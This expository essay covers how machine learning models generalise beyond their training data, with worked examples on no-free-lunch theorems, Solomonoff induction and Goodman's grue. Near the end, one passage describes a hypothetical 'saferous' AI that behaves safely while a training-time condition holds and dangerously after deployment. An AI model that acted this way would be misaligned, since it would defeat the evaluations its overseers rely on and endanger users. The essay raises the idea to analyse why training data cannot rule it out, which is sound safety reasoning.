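# Correct generalisation in machine learning: which completions of the data people accept, and why this is hard to specify

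## What does it mean to say that a model generalises?

In machine learning, generalisation is the step from a set of examples to cases outside that set. Developers train a model on a finite number of inputs and their outputs, and want it to return the right outputs for new inputs. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort this morning's. This requires a standard for what counts as right on the new inputs, but the examples only give the answers for the old ones.

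Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, which Gilboa and Samuelson (2010), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, use as a test question. The obvious next term is 16, because each term doubles the one before it, so that the n-th term is 2^(n−1). But the polynomial

g(n) = −n⁴/3 + 7n³/2 − 73n²/6 + 18n − 8

also takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and for n = 5 it gives 7. (After that it drops to −14 and then −78.) None of the four given terms counts against it.

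The *training data* in this example are the four given terms, each with its position in the sequence. A *model* is a function that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs outside the training data, so the doubling rule and g are both models. A *parameter setting* is one assignment of values to a set of adjustable numbers. Polynomials of degree four have five such numbers, and the setting −1/3, 7/2, −73/6, 18, −8 gives g. Other settings of the same five numbers also fit the four terms but continue differently. Neural networks work the same way with far more adjustable numbers, often billions. A *completion* is an assignment of outputs to all the unseen inputs that is consistent with the training data. The doubling rule's completion begins 16, 32, 64, and g's begins 7, −14, −78. The *intended completion* is the one the people who set the task would accept as correct, which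 for a school test is presumably the doubling one.

Gilboa and Samuelson give the question to two imaginary test-takers. Lloyd relies on the data alone, finds that many rules fit them perfectly, and chooses more or less at random. Sam also considers simplicity or elegance, and answers 16. Sam has an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one completion to another when both fit the data equally well. A learner needs some such bias. For sequences of zeros and ones, Gilboa and Samuelson prove that a predictor who goes by fit alone, and treats the best-fitting theories even-handedly, is right half the time in the long run, the same as guessing by coin toss. They think many different preferences would work, as long as the learner goes through the candidate theories in a consistent order and discards those that the data contradict.

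### The standard definition

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "generalisation": the process of forming a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of that rule to new data. Statistical learning theory gives an exact definition of success for the third.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains generalisation using mangoes on a market stall. Each mango has a colour and a softness, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and a label Y, good or not good. A model h takes the two numbers and returns a label. The mangoes the buyer has already tasted make up the sample S. The *error on the sample*, L_S(h), is the share of the tasted mangoes that h labels wrongly.

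The buyer wants to know about the next mango, though. So the theory assumes a fixed but unknown probability distribution D over pairs of mango and label, and it assumes that every mango, tasted or untasted, is an independent draw from D. The *true risk* of h is then

L_D(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y),

the probability that h gives the wrong label to a mango X that comes from D. The distance between L_D(h) and L_S(h) is the *generalisation gap*. Suppose h is wrong about 2 of 50 tasted mangoes and would be wrong about 15% of all the mangoes the stall could ever offer. Its sample error is 0.04, its true risk 0.15 and its gap 0.11.

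Some authors, including Sterkenburg and colleagues, use "good generalisation" to mean a small gap, but a model with a small gap can still often be wrong. If half of all mangoes are good, a model that always answers "good" will be wrong about half the time on both the sample and the stall, so it has almost no gap despite being useless. Outside the theory, people who say that a model generalises usually mean that its true risk is low.

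This account of generalisation assumes that all the examples are drawn independently from one source. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give an example where this assumption fails. An adversary flips every label in the training data and uses the result as the test set, so a model with no training errors gets every test example wrong. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the assumption a substantial one about the "uniformity of nature", which seems fair, since it amounts to supposing that future examples will come from the same source as past ones.

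Nobody can calculate L_D(h), because nobody knows D. The error on the sample is a poor substitute, since the training procedure selected h for its fit to exactly those examples. A model that memorised the tasted mangoes would have a sample error of zero. Practitioners therefore keep some examples back from training, the *held-out data*, and measure the error rate on those. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for this rate to be a sound estimate of the true risk. The held-out examples must be independent of the model, so the builders may not train on them; they must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to satisfy. With 10,000 held-out examples and a true risk of 10%, the measured rate will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true risk.

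The other two are harder to secure. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. They adjusted their designs in light of earlier scores, and this reuse gradually makes the model and the test less independent. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by following the original procedure, the models did 11 to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to subtle differences in how they had gathered the images, and less to the years of reuse. If they were right, they had sampled from a slightly different source despite deliberately trying to use the same one.

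When these conditions hold, a low error on held-out data is strong evidence that L_D(h) is low for that data source and that way of assigning labels. Both must be specified separately, because the definition does not determine them.

### Where the labels come from

The formula compares h(X) with Y and applies to any kind of Y. In weather forecasting, Y is mostly a later measurement. WeatherBench, a standard test for forecasting models, takes its values of Y from a record that combines hourly measurements since 1979 with the output of a physical model, which fills gaps and corrects errors. Y therefore depends a little on modelling, but a forecast of 20 degrees is still wrong if the temperature turns out to be 12, regardless of what anyone thinks of the forecast.

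ImageNet's labels can't be checked against a measurement, the way a forecast can be checked against tomorrow's temperature. Its curators took photographs from web search engines and paid at least ten workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge each one. They discarded labels on which the workers disagreed. Each remaining photograph has a single label, yet by one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about 20% have several plausible ones. The ImageNet competition partly allows for this by letting a model name five classes and counting the answer as correct if the official label is among them. This rule can give odd results. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's example, a picture of a dog sitting in a street has the official label "miniature schnauzer". The rule gives full marks to a model that answers miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan, but none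 to one that answers standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier, even though a person looking at the picture would find all five of the latter reasonable.

Whether a label of this sort is right depends on some mixture of convention and agreement, and can change with the circumstances. Ilievski and colleagues mention an old finding by the linguist William Labov that people may call the same vessel a bowl when the context suggests soup and a vase when it suggests flowers. The true risk treats such variation exactly as it treats noise in an instrument. If 70% of annotators would call a given picture a bowl and 30% a vase, the best possible model outputs "bowl" and has a 30% error rate on that picture.

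In other cases the standard is an intention. The person who wrote 1, 2, 4, 8 on the test paper had a continuation in mind, and answers are marked against it. A commenter on *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a 2023 forum post about how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, points out that programmers talk about their software in the same way. A programmer who says that her program did the wrong thing is comparing what it did with a specification or with an idea in her head. The mango example falls between measurement and verdict. "Good" presumably means that the buyer liked the taste, and a buyer who prefers sour fruit would give the same learning algorithm different labels.

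### Inputs that the source never produces

When there are only finitely many possible inputs, the true risk is a weighted sum over them:

L_D(h) = Σ P(X = x) · P(Y ≠ h(x) | X = x).

The true risk weights each input x by how often the source produces it, so a model's output on an input that the source never produces does not affect the risk. If the stall never sells a mango that is both dark brown and rock hard, two models that give such a mango opposite labels can have the same true risk. No amount of held-out data from the same stall will distinguish them.

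*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of this with a small language model. The model was trained on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb or aaabbb. Two rules together describe these strings: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the trained model eight-letter beginnings that already broke the rule about order, as the shorter abaa does, and so could never occur in the training data. A continuation could still follow the rule about numbers, for example by adding two b's to abaa. The model's continuations made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers also trained two more models with an extra signal, which rewarded equal numbers on such beginnings in one model and worked against them in the other. All three models reached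 the same minimal error on test strings from the same source as the training data, but they behaved very differently on beginnings that broke the rule about order.

Test error is the same for all three models, so it cannot show which one generalised correctly. Perfect knowledge of the source would not help either, because the probability of a continuation is undefined when its beginning never occurs. Someone who prefers the model that kept the numbers equal is relying on a view about which of the two rules matters more when they conflict.

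*Underspecification* is the general name for this situation, in which a training procedure can return models that score equally on held-out data but differ elsewhere. It matters because models are usually applied to inputs from a different source than their training data. This difference is called a *distribution shift*, and Ilievski and colleagues note that theory offers no general guarantees when there is one. In the newsletter essay *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning*, mindfulmodeler points out that textbooks cover how a model generalises from seen to unseen data from the same source, while users generally want it to generalise from training to application.

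### Two views of what makes a completion correct

For many tasks, one possible standard is that "correct" means "the completion people accept". On this view, a model generalises correctly on such a task when it returns the intended completion, and there is no further fact for it to get right. Many researchers write as if this were so, generally without arguing for it. In *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on neural networks, Reed and Marks (1999) describe the goal as finding a function that interpolates between the examples "in a reasonable way", and leave the reader to judge what is reasonable. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over "as desired", meaning as the designers desire.

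The rival view is that the process which produced the data determines the right answer, regardless of what people think. In Gilboa and Samuelson's analysis, a data-generating process unknown to the learner determines each observation, and a prediction is right when it matches that observation. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, likewise posit a target function that has a value for every input, and count a prediction as a failure when it differs from that value. They also describe a toy version of evolution in which no person judges anything. Each creature computes a fixed function. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number survive. After the numbers 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all agree on those three but may disagree about the fourth day's number, and the environment determines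 which of them are right.

The same reading is possible for 1, 2, 4, 8. Suppose the numbers came from counting the most pieces that a cake can be cut into with zero, one, two and three straight cuts. Four cuts make at most 15 pieces, so 16, the answer nearly everyone expects, would be wrong.

People's acceptance looks like a weak standard when they disagree about a completion or agree on a false one. The rival view also has a difficulty, because it needs a process with a definite answer for each new input. A target function over all inputs has one by stipulation, but the probability distribution used to define true risk has none for inputs the source never produces, such as the string abaa. In *We should avoid the assumption of data-generating probability distributions in social settings*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue that true distributions of this kind do not exist at all. If so,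 there is no hidden D for the model to match, at least for predictions about people.

The two views often lead to the same answer, so they are easy to confuse. When the test-setter produced 1, 2, 4, 8 by doubling, the process and the intention are the same. The forum post *Some thoughts on human abstractions* distinguishes them for the concept "tree" by contrasting the procedure people use to decide whether something is a tree with whatever is "actually" a tree. A plastic tree that fooled everyone who saw it would count as a tree under that procedure but would not be one.

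A defender of the first view can reply that people would withdraw their verdict once they touched the plastic, and would give up 16 once they heard about the cake, so the correct completion was always the one they would accept with full information. An opponent will answer that in both cases people changed their minds because of a fact about the object, and that this fact determines which completion is correct. That answer is persuasive for the cake, but it is harder to give for the vessel that is a bowl when it holds soup and a vase when it holds flowers, because those labels come from people deciding what to call things.

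## Why do the training data not settle the answer?

A learner has to infer the correct completion from the examples, whether "correct" means that people accept it or that it matches the process behind the data. When there are finitely many inputs and outputs, we can count the completions that fit the examples. For any input outside the training data, every possible output still fits them.

### Counting the completions

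Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A model is then a table with one row per input and one output in each row. There are k choices for each row, which makes kⁿ tables.

Training data with m different inputs fix m of the rows. The other n − m rows are still free, so k^(n−m) tables agree with the data. Now pick an unseen input x′ and ask how many of these tables have some particular output y′ there. That fixes one more row and leaves n − m − 1 free, so the answer is k^(n−m−1). It is the same number whichever y′ one asks about. Each of the k possible outputs at x′ therefore occurs in an equal share of the surviving tables, namely

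k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k.

That is the whole proof. The outputs in the training data play no part in it, only the number of rows they fill.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or nasty. Someone has tried six kinds and found them all nasty. There are four possible ways to label the other two. A learner that predicts "nasty" for both is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. A learner that predicts "tasty" for both gets the same scores overall.

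### Three observations and nineteen numbers

Ebtekar and colleagues work through a larger case, using the numbers from their toy version of evolution. Inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18, and the arithmetic is modulo 19, so only the remainder after division by 19 counts (20 is the same as 1, and −1 is the same as 18). The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0).

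Here n = k = 19 and m = 3, so 19^16 (about 288 quintillion) functions fit the data. Each of the nineteen possible values of f(0) occurs in 19^15 (about 15 quintillion) of them.

Most people would presumably answer 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But the rule

x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11)

fits too. At each observed input one of the brackets is zero, so the product vanishes and the rule returns x. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, and adding 361, which is 19 × 19, turns this into 9.

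Nearly all of the 288 quintillion functions are tables of random-looking numbers that nobody would propose, and it is tempting to think that the even split depends on them. It doesn't. Multiply the product by a number c from 0 to 18:

x + c(x−4)(x−8)(x−11).

All nineteen of these rules fit the data, for the same reason as before. At 0 they give 9c modulo 19, which runs 0, 9, 18, 8, 17, 7 and so on. No two values of c give the same result, because 19 would then have to divide 9 times their difference, and 19 is a prime that divides neither 9 nor their difference. The nineteen rules therefore produce each possible value of f(0) exactly once. For example, c = 17 gives f(0) = 1. The rules also produce each possible value exactly once at every other unseen input, since none of the three brackets is zero there.

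Statistical learning theory does not by itself favour f(x) = x over the rival rule, because the two belong to equally small classes of rules. Class size matters because the fewer models a learner considers, the less likely it is that one of them fits by luck. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 rules with powers of x up to x³, but only 19² = 361 straight lines, a₁x + a₀, including f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also has 361 members, including the rival rule, which multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9.

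Either class is enough to predict the third observation, f(11) = 11, from the first two, f(4) = 4 and f(8) = 8. Someone who considers only straight lines infers f(x) = x from those two observations, and someone who considers only the second class infers the rival rule. The second class looks like cheating, as Ebtekar and colleagues admit, because they built it from the rival rule after seeing the data. In practice, this objection is fair, since fitting the data is no evidence for a class tailored to them. But someone could have written down the same class beforehand, and then nothing in the three observations would count against it.

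### A uniform prior and a held-out test

A *prior* is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities assigned to models before seeing any data. The obvious way to avoid favouring any model is a uniform prior, which gives each of the kⁿ functions the same probability. When data arrive, the functions that contradict them are ruled out and the rest remain equally probable. By the counting result, the probability that f(x′) = y′ is then 1/k, the same as it was before any data, when it was k^(n−1)/kⁿ = 1/k.

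So the learner has memorised the data and learned nothing else. In the nineteen-number example, it gives f(0) = 0 a probability of 1/19 both at the start and after three observations, and it would still do so after eighteen observations that all agreed with f(x) = x. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, said that such a prior amounts to the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". This is a strong assumption about the world, even though the prior looks neutral.

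A held-out test lets the data reject bad candidates, but it does not determine the answers for inputs that are still unseen. Suppose a learner picks one of the 19^16 consistent functions at random and tests it on four held-out inputs. The function passes with probability 1/19⁴, or one in 130,321. If the learner keeps drawing, it will find a function that passes after about 130,000 attempts on average. That function is right about the three training inputs and the four held-out ones, which have in effect become training data because the learner used them to select it. On the other twelve inputs, it is a random choice among the functions that fit all seven observations, so it has a 1/19 chance of being right about each.

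A held-out test is still good evidence about a model fixed in advance, but it only helps choose among the models people propose. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that in experimental science, inductive bias enters through the hypotheses people think are worth testing.

### Wolpert's theorem

The mathematician David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a statement about learning algorithms, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. A learning algorithm A, in this setting, is a fixed procedure that takes training data S and returns a model A(S). The target f is the true function. The error in question is the *off-training-set error*, which is the true risk calculated only over inputs that do not occur in S. In the version without noise, for any distribution over the inputs and any size of training set that leaves some inputs unseen,

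(1/kⁿ) Σ E[off-training-set error of A(S)] = 1 − 1/k,

where the sum runs over all kⁿ targets and E averages over the draw of the training inputs. With two possible outputs the right-hand side is 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss. A appears on the left but not on the right, so every algorithm has the same average.

The proof uses the counting result again. For any training set, the algorithm returns one model, and at each unseen input only 1/k of the targets that fit the data give the same output as that model. This holds for every training set, so it also holds on average.

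Wolpert (1996) states the consequence loosely in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. For any two algorithms, there are "as many" targets on which the first does better as targets on which the second does, provided each win is weighted by its size. His best-known illustration compares cross-validation, the standard way to choose between several algorithms, with anti-cross-validation. Both train each algorithm on part of the data and test it on the rest, but cross-validation keeps the one with the lowest error and anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the highest. Averaged over all targets, the two methods do equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is difficult to produce a target on which anti-cross-validation does better.

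The theorem requires that each answer count as either right or wrong, with no credit for coming close. If the outputs in the nineteen-number example were ordinary quantities and the penalty were the squared distance from the truth, a learner that always guessed 9 would have an average penalty of 30, compared with 111 for one that always guessed 0. The theorem also requires leaving out the inputs in the training data, because a learner that remembers them would otherwise beat one that forgets them. This second condition makes little difference in realistic cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a million examples, including the training inputs changes the expected error by less than about one in a million.

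People dispute one condition, the uniform average over targets. Martin Sewell writes on his website *No Free Lunch Theorems* that Wolpert's result calls the whole of science into question. That would follow only if the uniform average were relevant to the problems scientists face.

### Real problems are not uniformly distributed

The no-free-lunch theorem averages uniformly over targets, which amounts to assuming a uniform prior. Under that prior, past observations give no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the theorem as comparing learning algorithms in a universe where learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that the algorithms all perform equally well on average.

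There is also evidence that the labels in actual datasets are not uniformly random. Random labels almost never compress. A thousand random yes-or-no labels take a thousand bits to write down, and the chance that some program at least 100 bits shorter would produce them is at most one in 2⁹⁹. But if a model predicts labels better than chance, we can record them in less space by storing the model once and giving short codes to the labels it rates as likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained neural networks to compress labels this way, for tables of data from several fields and for two standard collections of small photographs. For most of the tables and both collections, the model and codes together took far less space than the plain list of labels, so the researchers could reject the hypothesis of uniformly random labels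 with extremely high confidence.

That argument is convincing for the datasets people have collected. Ebtekar and colleagues object that the step from those datasets to a new problem is itself an induction, so the same counting applies to it. But if the correct completion is the one people accept, we have a separate reason to set the uniform average aside, because people who set a task nearly always have some rule or judgement in mind rather than a table of random numbers.

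Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms, without claiming that real problems are uniformly distributed. He says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the targets it will meet. Writing about search algorithms, for which he proved a similar theorem, he says that arguments for a non-uniform distribution do not by themselves establish which algorithm to use. In 1996 he put the burden of proof on the users of an algorithm, because as many priors favour its rivals. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this count still assumes uniformity, now over priors instead of targets, and that Wolpert has the burden of justifying that assumption. They seem right about the burden, but their criticism does not refute his point that non-uniformity alone is not enough to justify a particular algorithm.

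Suppose f takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. A prior that spreads its probability evenly over the 130,321 rules with powers up to x³, and excludes the rest of the roughly 2 × 10²⁴ possible functions, is very far from uniform. But each of these rules has four coefficients, so the three observations still leave nineteen rules, x + c(x−4)(x−8)(x−11), and each value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. Learning is possible with this prior, because a fourth observation leaves a single rule, which settles all the remaining inputs, and does so correctly if the target was in the class. A prior that allows only straight lines needs just two observations to settle on a rule, and gives f(0) = 0. One that allows only rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also needs two, but gives f(0) = 9.

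Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the theorem that needs no average. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the example, whatever model a learner returns after the three observations, about 42% of the consistent functions (18^16 of 19^16) differ from it at all sixteen unseen inputs. If one of these is the target, the learner is wrong everywhere outside its training data, while an algorithm that always returns that function is right everywhere.

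They go on to argue that many standard methods take as input both the data and a class of models that the user has chosen. Such a method can come with a guarantee relative to that class. For instance, if it picks the member of a finite class F with the fewest errors on m independent examples, the expected true risk of its choice is within √(ln|F| / 2m) of the best member's, whatever the source of the examples. For 361 models and 1,000 examples, that is about 5 percentage points. The guarantee is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because if targets really were uniformly random, even the best member of such a class would be expected to do hardly better than chance.

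This guarantee is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equally unjustified, because picking the model with the *most* errors has no such guarantee and tends towards the worst member of the class. But the bound depends on the class only through its size, so any two classes of 361 models get the same guarantee, even if every model in one of them is useless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of class needs its own justification, and that pressing for one leads back to David Hume's problem of how past experience can support any conclusion about the future. They take some comfort from the philosopher Elliott Sober's argument that every inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. A user can then defend a class using what is known about the task. In the nineteen-number example, nothing is known beyond the three observations, yet most people would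 still choose the straight lines, probably because they are simpler.

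## Can simplicity pick out the right completion?

Most people who see f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 would call f(x) = x the simplest rule that fits, and would expect f(0) = 0 for that reason. The general advice to prefer simple explanations is called Occam's razor. Statistical learning theory contains a proven version of this advice, but it concerns the size of a class of models. The proof does not cover comparisons between single rules, such as choosing f(x) = x over another rule that fits.

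### Small classes and simple rules

Suppose the outputs at 4, 8 and 11 were random whole numbers from 0 to 18, giving 19³ = 6,859 possible triples. Two points determine a straight line, so there are 19² = 361 lines, and each produces one triple. The chance that some line fits is therefore 361/6,859, or 1 in 19. If the learner considers every rule with powers up to x³, some rule always fits. Finding a fit is therefore some evidence of a pattern if the learner considers only straight lines, but no evidence if it considers the larger class.

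Ebtekar and colleagues call the class of straight lines H₁. Their class H₂ is equally large and contains the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, of which the one that fits the data gives f(0) = 9. Subtracting x³ − 4x² from each output reduces fitting a member of H₂ to fitting a straight line, so the chance of a lucky fit is again 1 in 19, and the two classes protect against one equally well.

A learner who starts with the wrong class will usually find out, because no rule in it fits the data. If the true rule is f(x) = x, a member of H₂ can match it at three inputs only when their sum leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 19. This holds for 51 of the 969 possible sets of three inputs. The set 4, 8, 11 is one of them, since its sum is 23.

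Learning theory measures the *capacity* of a class of models, roughly how many different patterns of labels its members can produce. A class is guaranteed a small generalisation gap, whatever the data source, if and only if its capacity is finite. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that this has little to do with whether the individual members are simple. A small class made up entirely of complicated models has the same guarantee. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their capacity is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs on which a suitable choice of α can produce any pattern of positive and negative values.

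A learner that considers only models with short descriptions has a small class, though a small class need not consist of such models. There are only 1,023 strings of zeros and ones with fewer than ten digits, so at most 1,023 models have a description that short. But the guarantee comes from the size of the class. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whom Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, wrote in 1978 that the simplicity of the members is "only incidental" to arguments of this kind.

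### Description length

To say that f(x) = x is simpler than its rival x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, we need a measure of simplicity that applies to single rules. The degree of the polynomial is one candidate, but it works badly for rules that aren't polynomials. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of rounding down to the nearest ten, which is easy to state in words. This function is 0 at ten of the nineteen inputs but not at all of them, so only a polynomial of degree ten or more can represent it.

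A more general measure is the length of a rule's shortest description in a chosen language. One language lists a rule's coefficients, starting with the highest power. In it, f(x) = x is "1, 0" and the rival is "1, −4, −6, 9". In another language, the reader always adds x³ − 4x² to the polynomial listed. The rival is then "−6, 9", while f(x) = x becomes "−1, 4, 1, 0" because its list has to cancel the added terms.

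A common way to turn lengths into a prior is to halve the probability for each extra binary digit, or bit. A coefficient with 19 possible values takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 bits. So f(x) = x is 361 times as probable as the rival with the plain language, but only 1/361 as probable with the other.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the computer U print x. U must be universal, meaning that it can imitate every other computer. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives Ray Solomonoff's definition of universality: for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any input, does what V does with that input alone. In effect, v is an interpreter for V's language.

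This gives a bound on how much the choice of computer matters. Take the shortest program for x on V and put v in front of it. The result prints x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of v.

The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for U. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on x. This is the *invariance theorem*. For instance, the lengths of a rule in the two coefficient languages never differ by more than three coefficients, or about 13 bits.

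Solomonoff used this idea in 1964 to define a method of prediction now called *Solomonoff induction*. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when its program is an endless series of fair coin flips. A given program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs contribute most to M(x). The predicted probability that the next symbol after x is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Nobody can compute M exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever produce more output, but computable approximations exist.

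*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that the number of wrong predictions Solomonoff induction makes on any computable sequence of zeros and ones is bounded by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and that using a different universal computer changes the number of errors only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues on such grounds that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of inductive inference.

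### Why the constant matters with few data

The constant is negligible for a sequence with millions of informative terms, but it can exceed all the information in a small task. A complete table of nineteen outputs, each from 0 to 18, takes 19 × 4.25, or about 81 bits, and the three observations take about 13. A dozen characters of ordinary text take about 100 bits. If the interpreter between two computers is that long, their simplest completions can differ at every unseen output without violating the invariance theorem.

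Such disagreements do occur. According to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), Solomonoff priors for different computers differ by a multiplicative factor determined by the length of the interpreter. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that, for sequences of any fixed length, choosing the right computer can give the prior any shape. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter call the choice of computer a big open question.

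More data can remove a given disagreement. Suppose a fourth observation gives f(0) = 0. Then f(x) = x is the only rule with powers up to x³ that still fits, and every other rule that fits needs at least five coefficients. So f(x) = x is the shortest rule in both coefficient languages. But someone could have started with a third language whose built-in terms make another rule short, one that agrees with f(x) = x at all four inputs and differs elsewhere.

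*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) acknowledges that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, but concludes that the method does not provide a universal prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the limitation more precisely, noting that the error bound is finite but can be arbitrarily large on any particular sequence.

One could try to pick a natural computer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers requiring the computer to have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but points out that one must then choose the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* instead averages over machines, and proves that if the average includes all universal machines, the result is the same class of priors as before. The user now has to choose the weights in the average.

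### An ordering that works in the long run

Gilboa and Samuelson's claim that many different preferences would work relies on a long-run theorem that does not depend on simplicity. Their learner ranks a countable set of theories before seeing any data, and always predicts with the highest-ranked theory that the data have not contradicted. Any ranking works as long as only finitely many theories rank at or above any given one. If the true theory is in the set and the process has no randomness, the learner eventually stops making mistakes.

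The proof uses the fact that only finitely many theories rank at or above the true one. Each of these either always predicts what the true theory predicts, or eventually makes a wrong prediction and is ruled out. After a finite time, the only ones left make the same predictions as the true theory.

The condition on the ranking is necessary. Suppose a learner predicting zeros and ones ranks theories that start with 1 above those that start with 0, and breaks ties by the second term, then the third, and so on. If the actual sequence is 0 forever, infinitely many theories rank above the true one. The learner predicts 1 every time and is always wrong.

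The theorem does not help with a short dataset, because moving any one theory to the top of a ranking that satisfies the condition produces another ranking that satisfies it. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, one acceptable ranking starts with the doubling rule and predicts 16, and another starts with the quartic polynomial and predicts 7. The theorem also gives no bound on how long the learner will take to recover from a bad start, because a false theory can agree with the true one for a million terms before they differ. Allowing different preferences is reasonable for an endless sequence, but on a test with four terms and one question, the answer depends on which ranking the learner uses.

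### Grue and the choice of vocabulary

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well. For an emerald first examined after t, the first sentence predicts green and the second predicts blue.

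The definition of "grue" mentions a time, which can make the word seem artificial, but Goodman points out that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. He introduces a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a definition of "green" that mentions a time, because it would apply to grue things examined before t and to bleen things otherwise. The two vocabularies are related exactly as the two coefficient languages are, and each makes its own favoured rule the short one.

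In any familiar programming language, a program for "grue" is longer than one for "green" because it needs an extra test for t. This difference is often enough to favour "green" when t is an arbitrary date, since the date itself takes many bits to write down. It is smaller when the change coincides with something easy to describe. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of "grue" about the safety of AI systems. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and fails once the system is in use, and call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every example of safe behaviour in the training data is also an example of saferous behaviour, so no amount of training data counts against a saferous model. If E is short to describe, a saferous model is also only slightly longer than a safe one, so description length counts only slightly against it.

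Measuring similarity instead of simplicity runs into the same problem. Suppose we measure similarity by counting the properties two objects share, and give each new object the label of the most similar known object. In 1969, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that this count is the same for every pair of objects if every possible group of them counts as a property. Take two ducklings, A and B, and a swan, S. They form eight possible groups, including the empty one. A and B are both in two of these groups, {A, B} and {A, B, S}. A and S are also both in two, {A, S} and {A, B, S}. With n objects, any two share 2^(n−2) groups. This is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling is as similar to a swan as to another duckling.

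The obvious remedy is to give more weight to groups such as "ducklings" than to groups such as "A and the swan", but the weights then determine which things count as similar. For example, with enough weight on stripes, a zebra is more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse.

### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People have often used "green" in past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue", and he held that we should extend the better-entrenched word to new cases. This gives the answer people expect about emeralds, but it makes the correct completion depend on the history of human language. That dependence suits the view that a completion is correct when people accept it. Entrenchment is less satisfying if the process behind the data determines which completion is correct, because it is unclear why people's past choice of words should affect the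 colour of the next emerald.

In a 1969 essay, the philosopher W. V. Quine appealed to *natural kinds*. He thought that green things form a kind and grue things do not, and that natural selection has given people an inborn sense of similarity that roughly tracks the kinds that matter. This explains well why people agree on "green", but it doesn't fully justify choosing "green" over "grue", because all the selection took place before t. Creatures that sorted things by "grue" would have survived just as well so far. Similarly, in the toy model of evolution by Ebtekar and colleagues, the survivors agree on past days and may differ on the next.

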